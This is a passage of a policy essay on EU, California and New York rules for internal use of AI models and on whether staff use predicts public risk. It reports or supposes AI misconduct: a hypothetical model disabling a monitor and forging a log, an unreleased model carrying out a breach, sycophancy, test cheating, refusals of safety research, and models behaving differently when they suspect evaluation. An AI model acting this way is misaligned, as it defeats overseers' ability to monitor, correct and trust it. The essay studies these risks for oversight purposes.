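### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots or hiring tools, and for the general-purpose models inside them. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" applies only to systems, and means supplying one for its first use, to a customer or for the company's own use.

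A company that gives a model only to its own staff may not have supplied it to a market. It may have put a system, such as an internal coding agent, into service, but the Act's heaviest duties for systems depend on the system's purpose. They apply to a tool that ranks job applicants, but usually not to a coding agent.

Other passages strengthen the argument that an internal research model falls outside the Act. Article 2 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes most testing and development before a model reaches the market. The recitals, introductory passages that guide interpretation, add that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to providing a product or service to others.

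The argument for applying this last exclusion is strongest when a small team studies a model that nobody uses to run the business. It would be hard to describe thousands of employees using a model for email, accounts and programming as scientific research. A regulator could also argue that a model is essential to a product when it writes most of the product's code, as Claude now does for Claude Code.

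The Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such risk. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends.

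Companies can sign the general-purpose AI code of practice to help show that they comply with the law. Signatories must assess and manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including its development. They run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development and a full risk assessment before release, but they don't have to send the AI Office a report on the model until they place it on the market. After the July incident, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Europe's incident rules might not cover the unreleased model that had carried out most of the breach.

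### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin. On 1 March 2027, it gives 3,000 employees a new model that is stronger than its public one and has fewer safeguards. It releases the model to the public on 1 July. The model is large enough to fall under all three laws, the company has signed the EU code, and it sends its summaries to the two states at the end of each quarter.

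| Date | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1 March | Published framework covering internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement about the company | Notice to the Commission that the model will pass the compute threshold |
| 1 March, staff start using it | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| 31 March | Confidential summary of any internal-use risk assessment, to the emergency office | The same, to the financial services department's office | Nothing |
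| 30 June | Another summary | Another summary | Nothing |
| 1 July, public release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Model report to the AI Office |

Regulators in both states might therefore learn of the risks from staff use after 30 days. If the company had started staff use on 1 April, regulators might not have learned of the risks until the end of June. The public would probably have to wait for the release, and the transparency report would not have to mention that staff had already used the model for four months.

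Suppose that on 10 April the model switches off a monitor during ordinary work and forges a log to hide this. The company discovers the tampering at noon that day and concludes that it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company then has to report to New York by noon on 13 April and to California by 25 April. If it concluded that the risk was not materially higher, it would not have to file an incident report with either state. Under the EU rules, tampering that harmed nobody would probably not count as a serious incident, even if the model had been released.

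A costly accident might not have to be reported in the United States. If an employee's agent wiped out $10 million of a supplier's data without deceiving anyone, the loss would be one hundredth of the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The EU code counts serious harm to property as a serious incident, which must be reported within 15 days, but the company could argue that this duty did not yet apply to an unreleased model.

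The penalties also differ. California can fine the company up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.05% of its annual revenue. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for this company would be about $60 million.

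### The case for and against covering internal use

The main argument for covering internal use is that harm can begin before release, as it did at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena add that companies' internal models will usually be stronger than their public ones, so a government that hears about models only at release will be behind. It would fall further behind if companies used their internal models to speed up research on the next ones.

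Voluntary disclosure has worked better than this argument might suggest. OpenAI published an account of the July incident without being required to, and some companies have let outside reviewers in. But a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so the most secretive companies would benefit from a voluntary system.

The burden of compliance is the weakest objection to the present rules, because a company that has already assessed its model needs little time to summarise the result four times a year. Reporting every odd action by an agent would be a much greater burden, because models often cheat on difficult tests. OpenAI proposed a narrower trigger: conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face incident but not a model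 that damaged only its own developer's systems.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a detailed report on an unreleased model could help a competitor, and a description of its weaknesses could help an attacker. Both states therefore keep internal-use reports out of public records and limit which officials can see them. But Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are of little use if they stay in a state agency with limited authority, particularly when the danger concerns national security. Sharing them confidentially with federal specialists would solve much of this problem.

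The most difficult objection is that reporting may discourage testing. A company that has to summarise any risk assessment it makes can reduce its exposure by making fewer or less rigorous ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports. They also recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not looking for risks. These requirements seem essential, because without them the most careful company would have the most to report.

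### Differences between staff and public versions

Neither American law expressly requires a company to describe how its staff build differs from the public one. The transparency report covers the released model, and the company largely decides what goes in the confidential summaries. It could file both accurately without mentioning that staff have a different system prompt or an extra agent to check their work. Neither law would have required Anthropic to disclose the staff-only experiment that helped hide Claude Code's deletion bug, because forgetfulness in a coding agent is not a catastrophic risk.

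Both states prohibit companies from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it said a public model was safe because its staff had used the model without trouble, but left out that the staff version had stronger safeguards.

The EU code comes closer to requiring a comparison. Its model report should describe the versions of a model that are on the market or in use, including differences in their protections against systemic risk. In the example, the company would have to explain in July that its staff had a version with fewer safeguards. But the report goes to the AI Office rather than the public, and it wouldn't have to list differences in features or prompts unrelated to systemic risk.

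New York could require more without passing another law, because the amended RAISE Act lets its office consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. For example, the office could ask companies to attach to each quarterly summary a list of differences between the staff and public configurations.

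## How far staff use predicts public risk

A list of differences between the staff and public versions would help a regulator judge the common argument that a tool is safe for the public because the company's own staff use it without trouble. Staff use does catch serious faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access and improved the safeguards before restoring it.

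Companies have little reason to publish the ordinary case, in which an employee finds a bug and a colleague soon fixes it. The documented cases are therefore mostly ones where staff use failed to catch the problem, or where nobody has said whether staff tried the change.

| Case | Layer that differed | What staff use missed | Who noticed first | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, default effort, 2026 | None documented | How much customers would mind weaker reasoning | Customers | Restoring the old default |
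| Claude Code, deleted reasoning, 2026 | A staff-only server experiment | Lost reasoning in resumed sessions | Customers | A code fix, and more staff on the public build |
| Claude Code, length limits, 2026 | None documented | A small drop in coding quality | Anthropic's engineers, while investigating complaints | Removing the line, and broader evaluations |
| Claude's servers, 2025 | The servers and chips handling each request | Misrouted requests and wrong tokens | Customers | Continuous evaluation on live servers |
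| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | None documented, but staff used it for other things | How harmful the flattery could be | Some staff testers had doubts, then customers complained | Restoring the old model, and evaluations for sycophancy |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A data file that staff had not run | A crash | Not reported | Sending files to staff first, then in stages |
| Grok, May 2025 | The system prompt | Unknown | X users | Compulsory review and published prompts |
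| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions, added by upstream code | Unknown | Unclear | Deleting the instructions, and tests on simulated threads |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | The model | Not a case of staff use | Outsiders | Stricter leaderboard rules |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | The model, which only staff had | Nothing reported | OpenAI | Pausing access, then new tests and monitoring |

These cases can't show how often staff use fails to predict public risk. The second column shows only one case, Claude Code's deleted reasoning, where a company has said that a staff-only difference made a fault harder to find.

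### Four premises

The step from "our staff use it without trouble" to "the public can use it safely" needs four premises:

1. Staff run the same configuration as the public.
2. Their operational profile, meaning the mix of tasks, users and conditions, resembles the public's.
3. They use the product enough to meet rare faults.
4. When they meet a fault, someone notices and reports it.

The premises don't all have to hold exactly, but their probabilities multiply. Staff would catch a fault that affects customers only if it is also present in the staff configuration, can arise in the kind of work staff do, comes up at least once, and is reported. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones are met, staff would catch the fault 0.8^4, or about 41%, of the time.

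### Whether staff run the same configuration

Trouble-free staff use is evidence only about the configuration that staff used. For example, staff experience with CrowdStrike's sensor was no evidence about the new file that crashed it. A company that changes its system prompt every week has at most a week of staff experience with the current one, even if its employees have used the product for years.

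Problems should appear in staff use first when the staff version has everything the public version has, plus some extra risk. The staff version is often riskier because it tends to have a newer model and wider permissions. But staff use can miss a fault if the staff version also has something that suppresses it, such as an extra agent that checks the model's work. It can also miss faults that come from something only customers have, such as a fallback model that answers blocked requests.

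Differences between the simulated and live software can cause larger forecasting errors than changes in what people ask. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour by replaying old conversations, and they measured these two sources of error separately. They isolated the effect of the software by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations in their simulation and comparing the results with real use. For the effect of the requests, they kept the simulation fixed and swapped in conversations that people had had with GPT-5.2. The software accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

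This result supports matching configurations, but it doesn't show that the mix of uses is unimportant. Both sets of conversations came from ChatGPT's customers, and staff differ from customers much more than customers differ from one model to the next.

### Whether staff use it as the public does

The term "operational profile" comes from software-reliability engineering. Musa's *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) defined it as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and recommended that developers test each function in line with its use. StickyMinds gives the example of a telephone product called Fone Follower. Its profile lists the probability of each operation, such as entering a phone number, processing a fax call or auditing part of the number database.

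Once a company knows the profile, it can calculate the overall risk per use as a weighted sum, *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + …, where *s* is the share of each kind of use and *f* is its failure rate. An invented example with two kinds of use shows how much the shares matter.

| Kind of use | Failure rate | Share among staff | Share among the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% |
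| Personal advice | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Failures per 100,000 uses | | 1.1 | 10.9 |

The public's failure rate is about ten times the staff's, although both groups use the same build and the model is equally reliable for both on each task. Almost all of the public's failures come from the tenth of public use that involves tasks staff rarely try.

A similar problem arises in ordinary software. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows how an upper limit on a program's failure rate changes when people start to use the program differently. In the simplest example, a shared section of code leads to one of two branches, and each of the three parts has ten lines. If testers send 99% of their runs down one branch and users then split evenly between the two, the limit becomes 17 times as high. Nearly all of the increase comes from the neglected branch,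 which makes up a third of the code and gets 50 times as much use as it did in testing.

If the testers instead divide their runs evenly, the limit doesn't rise, even when users later send 99% of their runs down one branch. Bishop calls this a "fair" test, and doubts that testers could achieve one for most real programs because of loops and shared subroutines. The figure of 17 doesn't apply to a language model, which has no separate branch of code for advice. But the example is a good reason to test unusual requests much more than their share of staff work would suggest.

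The best argument for relying on staff use is that a company can correct for a difference it has measured. *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011) covers crashes, hangs and usage among millions of Windows users. Of 18 usage characteristics, the five that mattered most included the number of applications a person ran and whether the computer came with Windows installed. All five differed between people who tried the beta version and people who used the finished product. Adjusting for these differences made predictions of quality about 59% more accurate. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives a statistical method for systems whose tests don't match their use.

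An AI company could do the same by measuring the failure rate for each kind of staff use and weighting it by that kind's share of public use. In the invented example, 10 million staff uses would include 10,000 requests for personal advice, with about 10 failures, enough to show that advice is riskier than coding. But this method requires some staff use of every kind. If employees never bring a mental health crisis to a work tool, the company can't measure a failure rate for that use.

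The company also needs an up-to-date profile of public use. In 2025, OpenAI was surprised by how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for personal advice. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a model was in use than between that model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A rough profile may not be good enough. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, which tested four reliability models on randomly generated programs, found that errors in the models' estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile.

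### Whether staff use it enough

Staff run enough sessions to encounter common faults. If a fault occurs in 1% of sessions on the public build, someone who runs 100 sessions has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of encountering it. After 300 sessions, the chance is 95%. Three engineers could run that many in a few weeks, so Anthropic had enough staff to find a fault this common, but they needed to be using an affected configuration and to recognise the fault when they saw it.

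Even a very large number of sessions without a failure doesn't rule out rare faults. If each session fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use a "rule of three", which takes 3/*n* as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* sessions without a failure.

Suppose staff run 10 million sessions without a serious failure. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 in 10 million. If the public runs a billion sessions a day, up to 300 could fail every day without contradicting the staff record, though the true number might be zero. If the company's monitor detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 600 a day, and if it detects a tenth, the limit is 3,000.

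The mix of uses makes the limit much weaker. In the earlier example, only 10,000 of the 10 million staff sessions involved personal advice, so the limit for advice is 3 in 10,000. The public would hold 100 million advice sessions a day, and up to 30,000 of those could fail. A company that quoted the overall limit of 300 would be using staff sessions that were nearly all about code as evidence about advice.

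The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent and equally risky. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) makes the same assumption in its basic model of accidents involving autonomous vehicles, and it is common in reliability work. The assumption overstates the evidence from staff use, because thousands of sessions by the same engineers on the same code repeat one another and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent sessions.

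### Forecasting faults that nobody has seen

Researchers can get more information from a small sample by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produces a safe reply today may produce a harmful one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. An employee normally sees one reply to each request, so a prompt with a chance of 1 in 10,000 looks the same as one with no chance. Researchers can tell the two apart by sampling many replies or by reading the probabilities the model gives to particular words.

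Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger group of users will send worse prompts. Jones and colleagues found that if *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a sample of *n*, then −log(−log *p*) rises roughly linearly with log *n*. They fit the line to the ten worst prompts in a small sample and extend it to a larger one.

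In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 prompts elicits the behaviour with probability 10^−4, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the probability will be 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 50 for the worst of 100,000. A small test in which nothing went wrong could therefore be used to predict that some prompt in a larger set will regularly elicit the behaviour.

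Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using prompts written by another model. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate could lead a company to release something dangerous.

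A second experiment is more relevant to staff and public builds because it varied the system prompt. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. An instruction found in only some users' products can evidently bring out behaviour that is rare elsewhere, although answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what an agent does.

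The method assumes that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts people will send after release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test what happens when the assumption is false. They suggest using past public conversations or a small beta test, and note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. A forecast from employees' prompts would therefore estimate the risk if the company had a hundred times as many employees. Even a very accurate forecast of this kind could be of little use for predicting the risk from public use.

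Newer work greatly reduces the number of samples needed per prompt to measure rare failures, though someone still has to choose the right prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which gives harmful replies more often, and then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to produce a given reply, it counts as only a thousandth of a reply.

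### Whether anyone notices and reports the fault

Employees can encounter a fault repeatedly without recognising it, as Anthropic's staff apparently did with Claude Code's length limits. If a fault occurs in 1% of sessions and employees report it in 5% of those, then 300 sessions give a 95% chance of encountering the fault but only a 14% chance of a report. The company would need about 6,000 sessions for a 95% chance of a report.

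Some faults produce no reports. When OpenAI used AI models to examine conversations in which a user's mood had worsened, some of the problems they found seemed imperceptible to the people involved. More use by staff or customers wouldn't reveal these problems, but an automated monitor might if it has a suitable standard to judge by.

Employees have advantages in reporting problems because they know whom to tell and can show an engineer the session. Customers' complaints are more numerous but much noisier. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about Claude's performance, four days after Anthropic had fixed the deletion bug and nine days before it explained what had happened. One employee on the affected configuration who had a saved session and suspected the harness might have been as useful as several hundred angry posts.

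A report also has to affect the decision, and the doubts of OpenAI's testers about the flattering ChatGPT update did not stop its release.

### Models that respond to who seems to be using them

Even if staff and customers typed the same requests into the same build, the model might respond differently. Language models pick up clues about who the user is and whether the situation is a test.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) showed that a model can give markedly different answers to the same question depending on whether it is asked in one user's logged-in session, in another user's, or on a system with no history. An employee whose history consists of code may therefore get a different answer about medication than a customer who has been discussing an illness would. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) found signals inside models that correspond to impressions of a user's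 warmth and competence. Higher values of these signals predicted answers that another model rated as better, though this doesn't prove that the impressions caused the improvement.

Some of these differences would favour staff. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B were less accurate when the biography described someone who was less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the United States. Those models are old and current ones may do better, but employees of American AI companies are unlikely to learn whether they do from using them at work.

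Clues that suggest a test have attracted more research. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of passages with the help of GPT-5. One passage imitated AI researchers, with technical vocabulary, long sentences and citations, and the other imitated ordinary users. They then asked several models whether the interaction was an evaluation. The researchers' style, which many AI company employees share, raised the rate of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points. Models that were told they were in real use still gave that answer 15% to 55% of the time.

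A staff build's system prompt could add stronger clues by naming an unreleased model, internal chat channels or projects that no customer would know about. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They simulated Claude Code working inside Anthropic and gave it AI research tasks that it had opportunities to sabotage. They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. But when answering without reasoning first, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%. With reasoning, the rates rose to 17.1% and 36.3%.

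The same study is more encouraging about staff use. When the researchers ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulation, the models could barely distinguish the results from records of the institute's real work with Claude Code. The best model picked out the simulated session 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine programming doesn't seem to look like a test to the models, and because staff use is real work, a model that treats it as real is correct.

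It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model whose output contains a marker associated with tests. The marker became more frequent when a line about evaluation was added to the system prompt, and almost disappeared when the added line denied that it was an evaluation. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that although researchers could read the difference between tests and real use inside three models, they had to intervene at several layers to change the models' behaviour much. Artificially strengthening the signal at a single layer had hardly any effect.

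The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A model that takes employees for testers might behave better with them than with customers, so the staff record would look too favourable. It might instead refuse more often. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, for example, frequently refused when Souly and colleagues asked for help with safety research that the models considered inappropriate. Baek and colleagues also suggest that models sometimes misbehave because they expect researchers to find it interesting. In the last two cases, staff would see more trouble than the public.

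None of these experiments compared a real staff build with the public one. A company could do so by running the same tasks with the same model and tools under both system prompts, and counting the differences in behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a similar comparison between tests and real use, measuring how much a behaviour changes when the task stays the same and only the apparent situation differs. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring awareness of tests separately for each configuration. Its evidence is slight because it ran each question only once per character, but the recommendation takes little effort to follow.

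*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A company drawing conclusions from staff sessions should at least check how often the model mentions being tested in those sessions.

### What each remedy repairs

If a company puts a fixed share of staff on the public build and removes them from staff-only server experiments, the premise about configuration holds for those employees. The share needn't be large. In a company of 4,000 people, a tenth of the staff running five sessions a day would produce 2,000 sessions, and a fault in 1% of them would appear about 20 times a day. If the company chose those employees at random, it could also compare them with colleagues doing similar work on the staff build. A difference between the two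 groups would be a warning even if no individual had noticed a problem. But this would do almost nothing to make the mix of uses more like the public's, because the 400 employees would still be engineers.

A staged rollout to a random sample of customers fixes more of the weaknesses of staff testing, because it tests the public configuration on the public's own mix of uses, with the remaining customers as a control group. It also covers enough sessions to detect subtle faults. A company would need about 430,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complaints from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000 sessions. A product with a billion sessions a day could collect those in minutes, though it should wait longer to include different times of day. The 4,000 employees, at five sessions each per day, would need 43 days.

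A staged rollout can miss problems if the company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's trial of its flattering model showed. It also finds faults by exposing some users to them. That is acceptable for a forgetful coding agent, but not for a failure so serious that one case would be too many.

Replaying public conversations through the new model tests it on the public's mix of uses without showing customers its replies. It can also cover far more requests than staff would think to make. However, it is still poor at finding the rarest faults, and the simulation can be configured differently from the live product.

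When Williams and colleagues replayed public WildChat conversations, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks. For a product like Claude Code, a public collection of coding sessions would be more useful than another million chats.

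Outside testers can cover uses that staff don't, because they can attack the product or try things no employee would do at work. They also help with reporting if they are free to publish. Their results apply to the public only if they test the public configuration, and to staff only if they know which configuration staff use. Souly and colleagues had to infer Claude Code's tools and how it manages a conversation by inspecting the requests it sent to Anthropic's servers. Their simulated internal version was realistic enough to be useful, but they had to guess how Anthropic's own internal version differed.

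Publishing the differences would have spared them some of that guesswork. It would let other people see when the premise about configuration is false, though it would not directly make any of the four premises true. A full list of flags would be out of date within days and might reveal unreleased products, so companies have some reason to resist a general duty to publish one. A narrower rule would be easier to follow. Whenever a company cites its own use as evidence of safety, it could state which model, system prompt and safeguards its staff had, what share of them used the public build, and roughly what they used it for.
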